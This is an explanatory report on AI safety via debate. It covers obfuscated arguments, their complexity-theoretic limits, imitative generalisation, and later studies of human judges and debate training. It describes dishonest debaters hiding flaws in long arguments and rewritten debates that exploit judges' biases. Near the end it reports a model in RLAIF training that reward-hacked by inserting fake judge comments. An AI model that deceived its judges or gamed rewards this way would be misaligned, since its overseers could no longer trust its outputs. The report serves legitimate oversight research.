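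Barnes and colleagues also described a counting problem in which the debaters know more but still can't find the error. They can count exactly within small blocks of numbers, but for most larger intervals they have only an estimate, which is too high as often as it is too low. They know the exact total for a few large intervals.

Suppose one of these intervals is 1,024 blocks long, and the dishonest debater claims a total that is 16 too high. To defend it, they estimate the count for each half of the interval, then raise both estimates equally so that they add up to the claimed total. Each half's count is now 8 too high on average. If the estimates are often off by more than 8, the honest debater can't tell which half is worse and has to choose at random. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen half in the same way.

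Each random choice discards about half of the remaining errors. After four rounds, about one of the 16 errors is left, somewhere in the remaining 64 blocks. Six more rounds reach a single block, and the chance that its count is wrong is roughly 1 in 64, so the judge usually checks a correct count and the false total is not refuted. In general, the honest debater will probably find no error if there are many more rounds than log₂ of the number of errors, which here is log₂ 16 = 4. The number of errors depends on how accurate the estimates are.

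The earlier prime-counting game had the same rules and differed only in the debaters' ability. In that game, the honest debater could calculate every count, so they always chose the false half.

### Two arguments that look the same to a judge

In their December 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano gave the problem a name. An obfuscated argument meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
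- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find by computation. It adds that a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw in debates where a debater loses by failing to find a flaw in the opponent's argument.

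The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument in which the opponent suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument. Suppose the honest debater has a long argument for a true conclusion, and it depends on nearly every step. The dishonest debater says that it must contain a mistake somewhere, but that they can't tell where. The judge now sees much the same thing in both cases:

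| | Obfuscated argument | Long honest argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | False | True |
| What its defender says | A flaw is too unlikely to matter | A flaw is too unlikely to matter |
| What the opponent says | There is a flaw, but I can't find it | There is a flaw, but I can't find it |
| A step the judge checks | Almost always correct | Always correct |

A judge who checks only a few steps will probably miss the flaw. If one of 1,024 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 922 for a 90% chance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same difficulty for the honest debater. If exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater knows which, the honest debater has to check every step, so debate no longer saves any work.

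The number of flaws in an argument matters as much as its length. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 papers support it. If the debater says that 50 papers do, one mistake is enough to overturn the conclusion, and ten random checks among the 50 have only a 20% chance of finding it. If the debater says that 66 papers do, at least 17 of them must be wrong for the conclusion to be false, and ten random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. An obfuscated argument has to be more like the case with 50 papers, where one mistake that is easy to miss can overturn the conclusion.

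For this strategy to work, the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument. This is easy to argue for a five-line proof, because if an expert can't find a flaw in it, there probably isn't one. In a long argument, the opponent might miss a flaw, or the honest debater may not know whether they would. Even if the honest debater does know, that knowledge may come only from experience with many similar problems, which is hard to pass on to a judge.

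Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might require an infeasible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, and that the result was hard to distinguish from honest play. This made it look more like a general dishonest strategy than a peculiarity of certain mathematical questions.

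### The factors of RSA-2048

In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater says yes, because a primality test shows that the number is composite (a product of smaller numbers). Such a test can show that factors exist without finding them. The honest debater justifies the test by arguing that a certain lemma (a smaller mathematical result) is true, and that it implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

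The dishonest debater picks some number X and answers no:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that both claims seem about equally likely to be false. Taken literally, the two claims are too easy to refute, because one factor of RSA-2048 is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is larger. Claim 1 must therefore be false if X is above the square root, and claim 2 must be false if X is below it. The dishonest debater can fix the argument by considering only numbers below the square root, since any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root.

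With this repair, the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but not which. If they could tell at every step, they could factor RSA-2048 in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range. The security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use a version of the same example with more than two intervals. They note that both debaters can run the efficient Miller–Rabin primality test and be confident that a factor exists. Both therefore know that the dishonest debater's argument is wrong, but neither can identify the false claim.

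The dishonest debater can also make the honest debater's complaint about the honest proof, saying that the proof of the primality test must contain a mistake, in either the lemma or its application, although they don't know which. As the debaters expand the two arguments, each debate eventually reaches a statement that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. This statement is always correct in the honest proof and almost always correct in the dishonest argument, so the judge would see the difference only by happening to reach the range that contains the factor.

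Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular argument to fool a judge. The honest debater can explain that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If a capable opponent looks for a mistake in the proof and finds none, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is no evidence that the number has none. Barnes told Filan that the proof would not be very long, and one reader of the report reasonably asked why the judge couldn't check all of it. Judges could also learn to reject any argument that requires the opponent to solve a famously hard problem.

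Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so an expert's failure to find a mistake isn't always good evidence that there is none. A dishonest debater can construct an obfuscated argument even when the problem isn't famously hard.

### A general recipe

Barnes and Christiano described a method that starts with any answer, true or false. The debater picks a related sub-claim that meets the following conditions:

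- If the answer is right, the sub-claim is probably true.
- If the answer is wrong, the sub-claim has about a 50% chance of being true.
- If the sub-claim is false and the judge accepts it anyway, the debater can use it to support the answer.
- It sounds like something an honest debater would say.

The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements with further sub-claims chosen in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater may be defending something true, which is easy to do. Otherwise, they have accumulated many relevant false claims that the opponent has failed to challenge, and can use them to support the false answer.

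The Bernoulli argument rests roughly on two claims that both sound like ordinary physics, that "the pressure is higher in one pipe" and that "higher pressure makes water squirt further". If the two jets reach equally far, at least one of these claims must be wrong as the argument uses it, but a debater who is unsure about the pressure in the pipes may not know which.

The dishonest debater can use such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. When the two debaters are copies of one model, the argument works best if the dishonest copy doesn't know, because anything it knew, the honest copy would know too. Cross-examination doesn't help, since the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently and has no hidden meaning to reveal.

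### The same recipe in formal logic

The recipe is easiest to check in formal logic. The statement P ⇒ Q, or "P implies Q", is false only if P is true and Q is false. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to prove a false statement F. They pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claim both A and A ⇒ F. Together these claims imply F, so one of them must be false.

To defend A, the debater picks another even-chance statement, B. To defend A ⇒ F, they pick a third, C. This gives four leaves, the claims at the bottom of the tree:

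- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together imply A, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together imply A ⇒ F. The tree's logic is therefore valid, so the error must be in a leaf.

If A is true, 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, because an implication with a true conclusion cannot be false. But A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, 2.1 therefore goes from something true to something false, so it is false and 2.2 is true. If C is false, 2.1 is true, and 2.2 is the claim that goes from something true to something false. When A is false, the same reasoning applies to the other pair, with B in place of C:

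| Facts | The only false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | 1.1 |
| A is false and B is false | 1.2 |
| A is true and C is true | 2.1 |
| A is true and C is false | 2.2 |

Exactly one leaf is false in every case. If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being false.

The debater can repeat this step on any statement S by picking a new even-chance statement B and replacing S with B ⇒ S and (B ⇒ S) ⇒ S. Both new statements are true if S is true, and exactly one is false if S is false. The number of leaves doubles at each level, but there is never more than one false leaf. After ten levels, 1,023 of the 1,024 leaves are true.

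The honest debater has to guess correctly at ten branches in a row, and the chance of doing so is 1 in 1,024. In the earlier scoring example, they would lose 20 points by making ten guesses, for an expected reward of about 0.1. Under the rule on conditional answers, the honest debater can say that the claims can't all be true, but this doesn't help them show the judge which one is false.

A judge might well be suspicious of a claim as contrived as (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. The logical version proves that one error can be spread thinly over any number of leaves, but not that a debater can do this with claims that sound natural. The physics examples are more relevant to that question.

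### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, though they judged the results mostly by eye. They published argument trees for three questions: the iceberg, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string.

Each node in these trees is a question with an honest answer and a dishonest one. Together, the dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply its dishonest answer. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to two questions is supposed to imply "It speeds up". A tree is flawed if this implication fails at any node, or if any dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest alternative.

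The train question is apparently "Switch" from Epstein's book. A Physics Forums post by 15ongm, *Conservation of Angular Momentum & Energy question*, quotes a version in which a streetcar coasts without friction around a large circular track, then switches to a smaller circle. The reader must say whether its speed is now greater, less or unchanged. An answer sheet from the University of California, Santa Barbara gives "unchanged" as the answer. The rails push the streetcar at right angles to its motion, which changes its direction but not its speed.

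A debater can easily make a flawed case for "greater" by comparing the streetcar to a spinning skater. A skater turns faster after pulling in their arms because their angular momentum stays the same. If the streetcar's angular momentum also stayed the same, halving the radius of its track would double its speed. But the rails change the streetcar's angular momentum as it moves from one circle to the other. The student who posted the question thought the speed was probably unchanged, but couldn't reconcile this with a teacher's remark that the track does work on the streetcar.

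An expert can answer the skater argument in a sentence, but the error is much harder to find in the trees that Barnes and Christiano published. At each early branch it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every node. One reader noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball-on-a-string tree spread the doubt evenly over all the parts. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same figures.

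Dishonest debaters can also use this tactic in free-form debates. Barnes and Christiano gave several examples, including one in which one debater explained an argument while the other asked questions, and then they swapped roles. The tactic's benefit was less obvious in free-form debates because a dishonest debater already had many other tactics.

### How honest arguments compare

If honest arguments were much shorter or simpler than obfuscated ones, a judge could learn to tell them apart. Barnes and Christiano therefore laid out parts of the honest arguments for the train and iceberg questions in the same form as the obfuscated ones. The train argument had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The iceberg argument had more than 20 with only one branch expanded to a leaf.

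In the iceberg tree, too, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had been asked to decide one of the nodes, because whoever built the tree had not thought carefully enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available to support it. To fix this, the honest debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument to cover gravity and the buoyancy from both water and air. An honest argument can therefore be long, complicated and temporarily indefensible even when its conclusion is right.

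The debaters also disagreed very little about the individual leaves, at most between about 100% and 96%. A dishonest debater who gives each step a 96% chance of being right sounds reasonable. But if an argument needs 30 such steps and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. The dishonest debater can therefore reject the whole argument while almost agreeing with each step.

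The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the honest answer for a leaf to favour the honest debater. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.99% probability of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the honest answer gets the better expected score only if the judge thinks the claim is more than about 99.3% likely to be true. A careful person with five minutes and little knowledge of physics might reasonably be 98% sure, which would favour the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect a judge to be so confident.

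The researchers also considered recognising an obfuscated argument by its difference from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but honest arguments often differ from that reasoning too. An expert may see the answer to the iceberg question at once by using a shortcut or an intuition. In a debate, they have to justify the shortcut to the judge or set out the whole argument without it, and the result may look nothing like their own reasoning.

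A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. According to the reply in the report's comments, this was the obvious next step, but the evidence may be hard to put into words. An experienced physicist may simply feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice something "a bit fishy" about an argument from forces when an argument from energy would usually be simpler, but she said that in a debate about quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

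## Why did the researchers stop trying to fix the problem with new rules?

After each kind of loss, the team asked whether different rules would have prevented it, and for most kinds they would have. Limiting each round to one claim stopped debaters from dodging questions, and cross-examination stopped them from changing what their words meant. Barnes told Filan that the team adjusted the rules to learn which problems were "contingent", meaning faults in one particular set of rules, and which were "deep". She thought the rules themselves were in some ways irrelevant. The researchers kept changing them until they met a problem that no change seemed to fix, which would need "a completely different approach".

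The problem was obfuscated arguments, which are too big for either debater to understand. Barnes and colleagues identified it in early 2020 as the next thing to work on, but they still had no solution by December. The rules that narrowed a debate all relied on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's error was, and new rules couldn't give the debater that knowledge.

### What a judge can still trust

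An honest debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can only pick branches at random. Barnes pointed out to Filan that it would then work equally well to have one model write the argument and the judge examine a randomly chosen part of it, with no opponent.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge can check 50 of them, chosen at random. If one step is flawed, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If 200 steps are flawed, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 100,000. At least 44 steps must be flawed for the judge to have a 90% chance of finding one.

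Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A small argument, such as one with 50 steps, may qualify because the judge can check all of it. A robust argument, which is wrong only if it contains many flaws, may also qualify. The earlier claim supported by 66 of 99 papers is robust in this sense. A mathematical proof usually isn't, because one bad step can ruin it.

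Punishing any discovered flaw very heavily could make up for the 5% chance of detection only if judges almost never mistook a sound step for a flawed one. A judge who makes that mistake once in a hundred steps will wrongly find at least one flaw in 39% of sound arguments after 50 checks, so the penalty would mostly fall on honest debaters.

Arguments within the limit can still be too large for an unaided person to check. A developer can pay for many more checks than one reader could make, and can train a model to do most of them. But Barnes and Christiano thought the arguments might have to stay small compared with the computation used to train the debaters. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that were small or robust enough.

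### From PSPACE and NEXP to MA

In complexity theory, the corresponding class of problems is MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, a wizard, can find any proof, however hard it is to discover, and sends it to Arthur in writing. Arthur has only polynomial time to check it, but may toss coins, for instance to decide which parts to examine. A problem is in MA if two conditions hold:

- When the answer is yes, Merlin can send a proof that Arthur accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
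- When the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof with a probability of at most 1/3.

Arthur can repeat his check with new coin tosses to make the chance of error as small as he likes. MA is therefore much like NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, except that the check uses some randomness. The proof must be short enough for Merlin to write down and Arthur to read.

The results for PSPACE and NEXP allowed exponentially long arguments, but only because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

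This greatly reduces the range of questions debate can settle. Irving and colleagues had said in 2018 that a judge who checks a model's answer without any debate can handle problems in NP. Many complexity theorists suspect that NP and MA are the same class. If so, adding an opponent does not extend the range of questions a judge can settle in this idealised setting. An opponent can still save the judge time by pointing to an error, if it knows what the error is.

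The MA limit is less certain than the PSPACE theorem. Barnes told Filan that the proofs connecting debate to Merlin–Arthur procedures had been "a bit of a headache", and that the team was not sure it had got everything right. The reasoning is fairly simple if the conclusion depends on every step and the debaters have no idea where the flaw is. An equivalent spot check is harder to find when the conclusion needs only one of several lines of support to hold. Barnes hoped someone with the right background would do the proofs more neatly.

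Barnes and Christiano admitted that complaining about a complexity class might look academic. They took the complaint seriously because they thought the same limit had caused serious trouble in the debates between people.

### Proposals for dealing with hidden flaws

The proposal to have both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate is still subject to this limit, since it works only for arguments short enough to write. Barnes and Christiano added that anyone able to check that many steps doesn't need an elaborate debate. The debaters could write out their entire proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every line. An argument of 1,000 steps would take 1,000 small judgements. This approach would be hopeless for the full count of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, and debates were meant for cases like that.

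A judge could instead distrust any long argument whose conclusion depends on every step being true. This would probably stop obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments often have the same form, as the train and iceberg trees did. A judge following this rule would seldom be misled but would often have to reject the right answer.

A rule that debaters must argue for a conclusion the same way they came to believe it would also penalise honest experts, who often have to replace their own shortcuts with longer explanations that a layperson can follow.

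A further debate about whether an argument is obfuscated would help only when the honest debater can explain why they suspect it is, as with RSA-2048. According to a reply in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's report, a dishonest argument only has to look ordinary to the judge, even if an expert finds it suspicious.

### Knowledge that experts can't write down

A simple mechanics problem shows how a suspicion can be hard to explain. Suppose a ball slides from rest, without friction, down a curved ramp 5 m high, and we want its speed at the bottom. An argument from energy takes one line. The ball's potential energy, mgh, becomes kinetic energy, ½mv², so v = √(2gh), or about 9.9 m/s, whatever the shape of the ramp. An argument from forces must account for the slope at every point and add up all the small changes in speed. Both are valid, but the argument from forces has many more places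 to hide a mistake.

A physicist learns to prefer the energy method for such questions by solving many of them, but an opponent could reply that, in their experience, forces work better. Barnes described to Filan how a debate would in theory settle this. The honest debater claims that the energy method did well on the first half of all the problems they have seen, and equally well on the second half, and invites the opponent to challenge either claim. The challenged half is then split in the same way. With 10,000 past problems, 14 halvings would be enough to reach a single one.

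In practice, neither debater remembers how well each method worked on each problem. Like any efficient learner, they kept the habit of using certain methods without keeping the record of results. They can't tell which half of a false record contains the error, so a debate about intuition has the same difficulty as the argument it was supposed to expose.

Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that people know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data. Debate can check step-by-step reasoning, but a learned pattern has no steps to check. They thought experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more questions than they could support with a written argument of reasonable length that a layperson could verify step by step. An expert's concepts shorten the reasoning, but the expert may trust them because of long experience and be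 unable to derive them from anything simpler.

This can defeat the honest debater in two ways. Every argument the judge could understand may be so long and unwieldy that the expert's concepts don't help to find errors in it. Or there may be an argument that fits the expert's concepts well enough for the expert to notice any flaw, but the expert can't convince the judge that they would notice it.

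Translating everything into simple steps is possible in principle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that human judgement and a model's reasoning are both computations, so by a common assumption in computer science, one can imitate the other with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. That increase can still be enormous. If the human version needs the square of the model's number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. The post gives the example of a model that has learned a fast rule of thumb from its training data, which a person could only confirm by going through a comparable amount of data.

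Barnes had some hope that models would explain themselves better than people do. She suggested to Filan that people may discard their reasoning simply because they have rarely needed to keep it, whereas training by debate would reward a model for reasoning in ways it could later explain. The team had no evidence on whether this would happen.

### Why amplification has the same trouble

Switching to iterated amplification would not have avoided the problem. In amplification nobody is trying to win, but a person still has to divide a question into sub-questions and rely on a model's answers. According to another reply in the comments on the December report, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a division that includes sub-questions the model can't answer.

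In the RSA example, a person who wants to know whether the number has any factors might ask one copy of the model about possible factors below X and another about those above it. Neither copy can find a factor, so each says there probably isn't one, and the person wrongly concludes that the number is prime. A sensible person would use a primality test instead, but on an unfamiliar question they may not know how to divide it sensibly. A tree of sub-questions that leads to a wrong answer can look just like one that leads to a right answer until someone works through the whole tree.

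A reader later looked for the separate post on this promised in the reply, but couldn't find it. The argument is still plausible, and it mattered because Barnes was studying debate mainly to learn about amplification. She told Filan that a strategy that lets a dishonest debater win or force a draw corresponds to a possible failure of amplification, so a limit that affected only debate would have worried her much less.

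### Learning the prior

If the missing knowledge comes from patterns in data, one option is to supervise how a model learns those patterns. Christiano proposed a method for this called "learning the prior", a prior being what someone considers plausible before seeing the data. Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

Her main example is about recognising dog breeds. In a set of labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow, but in a second, unlabelled set, some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the first set may learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. This rule fits the labelled photographs as well as the correct rule does, but it fails on the photographs of huskies on grass.

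People who have never heard of huskies would still find the snow rule odd, because they know that the name of a breed should describe the dog and not the background. Imitative generalisation uses this judgement. The developer searches for a set of written instructions, z, that tells people how to label the photographs, and gives each candidate the score

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any data. The other term is the sum, over all the labelled photographs, of the log probability that people following the instructions would assign to the correct label y for photograph x.

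Suppose there are 20 photographs of huskies and three candidate instructions, with these invented figures:

| Instruction: "A husky is…" | Plausibility | Probability of the right label, per photo | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a large, fluffy dog like a wolf | 1 in 10 | 90% | −4.4 |
| any dog in a picture with a lot of snow | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | −9.0 |
| a small dog with curly hair | 1 in 10 | 5% | −62.2 |

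The data rule out the small curly dog, and human judgement rules out the snow. People then use the winning instructions to label some photographs from the second set, including huskies on grass, and a model learns to imitate their labels. People, rather than the model, therefore generalise from snow to grass. Models can also learn to predict the human judgements of plausibility and fit, so people don't have to score every candidate.

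For physics, the instructions might include advice on when an argument from energy is more reliable than one from forces. The developer would test that advice once against all the data. Debaters could then cite it as something learned from data, without reconstructing a record that neither of them remembers.

The example is artificially easy, because a few sentences can describe a husky. Everything a large model has learned about images would fill an extremely long text, and people might need debate or amplification to find the relevant parts. Searching over long texts is much harder than training a network the usual way, by adjusting its numbers in small steps. It is also unclear how anyone would write instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

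Barnes therefore considered replacing the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". This could be far more practical. A blind person working from text alone would have to go through a photograph pixel by pixel, but could name the breed quite easily if the network detected pointed ears and a thick coat. But the labels might be wrong. If someone labels the snow detector "husky", the network does just as well on the training photographs, so the method depends on people noticing that the supposed husky detector doesn't respond to ears, tail or fur.

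A harder problem is that the instructions could just say to copy the answers of some large neural network. These instructions would fit the data perfectly, but people would again be trusting a network they don't understand. A more informative set of instructions could beat them only if human judges found them implausible enough, and Barnes did not know how to represent a model's knowledge so that such a set would exist.

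Beth Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". In April 2021 she told Filan that she and Christiano had no version "that actually seems like it would work", although it felt like the right direction. She described Christiano as "vaguely optimistic". She worried that one of the changes needed to make the method practical might destroy its advantages.

### What the team gave up

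The researchers gave up hope that debate could verify anything a model had learned, provided there was an argument for it that a person could follow step by step. Barnes and Christiano also concluded that experiments with human debaters were probably no longer the best way to make progress, and that theory or machine learning experiments would be more useful for studying how models learn from data. By the time of the interview, Barnes had stopped working on debate, and Christiano had left OpenAI to start his own research organisation.

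The December report still presented the latest version of the rules as a solution to evasion, ambiguity and the other problems they were designed for. The researchers had not shown that debate can never deal with obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano left open the possibility of finding a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Barnes also thought it plausible that amplification or debate, combined with something like imitative generalisation, would cover all the ways a model can know things, though she was not confident that nothing else was missing.

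## How strong is the evidence from these experiments?

OpenAI's debates are much stronger evidence that some rules fail than that others work, because a single debate can reveal a winning dishonest strategy, but it takes many to show that a new rule has stopped it.

The team's target was for honest debaters to win more than 90% of the time. To be reasonably sure of having beaten it, the team would have needed at least 29 debates without a loss, or 46 with one loss, because a debater whose true win rate is only 90% has slightly less than a 5% chance of winning 29 debates in a row. Neither Barnes and colleagues nor Barnes and Christiano published win rates or the number of debates, so readers can't tell how close the later rules came to the target.

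### What outsiders can check

Readers can verify some of the failures without statistics. Anyone who works through the iceberg argument can see that "the iceberg's displacement" has two readings and that the argument fails under both. But readers have to trust the team about how often such arguments won. The team reported that dishonest debaters often succeeded, which could mean they won a third of the debates or nearly all of them. Several documents that the reports link to are no longer public, so outsiders can't check them for a more exact figure.

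The team also tested many of its rules on itself, and Barnes sometimes argued both sides. Someone who plays both roles can't be surprised by the opponent, so such a debate is weak evidence of who would win between strangers. It is better evidence for the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a model that debates a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same knowledge, and one person in both roles is the closest human equivalent. Barnes couldn't find the flaw in her own argument about the two pipes, even though no opponent was hiding it from her.

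Nearly all the later questions came from physics, which kept the experiments manageable because each puzzle had one right answer that the researchers could look up. Many questions that people might ask an advanced AI system, such as which policy to adopt, have no such answer. Barnes told Filan that once the rules ask for the "better" answer, debaters can start arguing about the consequences of the judge's choice. She recalled a policy debate in which one team said the judges should favour its answer because doing so would make policy debate more fun, and therefore better for students. Physics puzzles, such as one about floating ice, leave little room for such appeals, so they can't show how judges would respond to them.

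The researchers mostly assumed that judges would follow their instructions, but Barnes thought a persuasive debater might talk a judge out of applying the rules. She and Hubinger considered a deliberately silly case in which the debater tells the judge they will suffer horribly unless they choose its answer. If that worked, the rules about claims, objections and cross-examination would offer no protection.

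### Barnes's own assessment

Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the result on obfuscated arguments was "really not very solid". She said the researchers had "eyeballed" the arguments they constructed and were convinced enough to move on to other work, but had not established the result in a way that other people should necessarily believe.

She wanted someone to test whether people can produce obfuscated arguments, and whether readers really can't distinguish them from honest arguments broken down in the same way. The team's reports describe no experiment in which judges read both kinds and tried to tell them apart.

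Barnes doubted that a failure to reproduce the problem of obfuscated arguments with people would prove much. People may be bad at inventing such arguments because they don't normally think that way, while training on debate could make models very good at it. This is reasonable, but it means experiments with people can confirm the problem more easily than rule it out. Convincing evidence that the problem is rare would probably have to come from trained models.

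Barnes raised further doubts four years later, in comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which proposed a newer debate protocol. She wrote that her general recipe for obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She also thought it plausible that her honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

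In the ice-cube puzzle, for example, an honest debater could give the argument from weight and then separately add up the meltwater from above and below the surface. A judge who doubted one argument would still have the other. If Barnes is right about the tactics, some of the losses show more about how hard it is to debate honestly without much practice than about the limits of debate.

### A demanding target and few debates

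Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, still thought Barnes's experiments at OpenAI had a higher standard for success than some of the later ones. He wrote in the same comments that follow-up experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments, and that too little empirical work had got into the details as a result. He hoped for more studies with people and for data sets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

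Barnes replied that the choice of standard affects the whole design. Showing a statistically significant improvement over a baseline takes many examples, so each one has to be quick and shallow. She preferred well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted to know whether they reach the right answer "with very high reliability".

Telling 60% accuracy from guessing takes about 200 verdicts. If each verdict requires an hour from each of two debaters and a judge, that is about 600 person-hours of work. Five debates can reveal a failure to meet a 90% target and take only 15 person-hours, which leaves time to find out why the honest debater lost.

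OpenAI's researchers looked for cases where the honest debater lost, using misleading questions and hostile opponents. A long run of honest wins under these conditions would have been impressive, but they never published one.

Researchers who study a few losses closely may also misread the cause. Barnes's later doubts about her honest debaters are an example. Comparing debaters trained in different tactics could have helped show whether honest debaters lost because they played badly or because the rules were bad, but it would have required many more debates.

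### Human judges after 2020

Most later studies with human judges went back to comparing results with a baseline. Two studies from 2022 used short debates about reading-comprehension questions and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues note in their review of this work that results were better in 2023 and 2024, when debaters could quote from a text the judge had not read. The debaters in these studies had little reason to build arguments with hundreds of steps, so the researchers could easily have missed obfuscated arguments even if they are common elsewhere.

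Carro and colleagues hid no text in their own study of October 2026. After a debate, 53 of 92 lay judges (57.6%) were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. Even the top of this range is far below OpenAI's target.

Counting only the most confident judges improved accuracy somewhat. In a larger group that also included people who later discussed the debate with others, about 28% rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of those were right. When several judges' votes were combined, with more weight for confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

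Carro and colleagues did not test the conditions that gave OpenAI's team the most trouble. They acknowledge that their questions were difficult because the content was unfamiliar, and required no long chain of reasoning. Their debaters also argued for assigned statements, so the study measured average performance. A dishonest debater able to search for the false claim most likely to fool a judge might have won more often.

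In another study from October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues deliberately tried to sway judges. They had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both knew the whole story and were forbidden to invent evidence, while the judge knew only what the debaters said.

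The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement:

- giving too much weight to whatever comes first (anchoring)
- overlooking logical fallacies
- trusting technical-sounding language
- preferring longer arguments

Rewriting one side moved verdicts towards it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four techniques were similar, between 7 and 11 points, but too few people saw each technique for any one result to be statistically significant.

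The average probably overstates what a typical attempt would achieve, because Liu and colleagues first tried the rewritten debates on six AI judges and kept only those that swayed at least one judge in the intended direction and none in the other. But they wrote the manipulations from general descriptions of human biases, and a model trained on judges' verdicts might find more effective manipulations.

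Only 30% of people who read a rewritten debate could later identify the manipulated side. Those who identified it had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so recognising the technique may offer some protection.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Part of this difference may come from some stories being easier than others, rather than from speaking order. The study used only four stories, and that debater spoke first in every version of two of them and second in every version of the other two.

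Liu and colleagues' debates had no rule that narrowed the dispute to one claim. Judges had to decide which case sounded better overall, as in OpenAI's free-form debates, and style influenced them. This supports OpenAI's reason for changing its rules, but doesn't show whether the new rules would have prevented style from influencing judges. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. That is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier finding that judges do well when debaters can point to a quote or a pixel that settles a dispute.

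### What models learn when they train to win

Developers would use debate to train models, and training can reinforce strategies that a human volunteer would never think of. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model learns from rewards that another model assigns. Reward hacking means that the first model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

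The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both a solver, which answered the problem, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the exchange and gave eight verdicts. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

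Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. It was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Barnes had worried that debaters might manipulate the judge in this way instead of arguing about the question.

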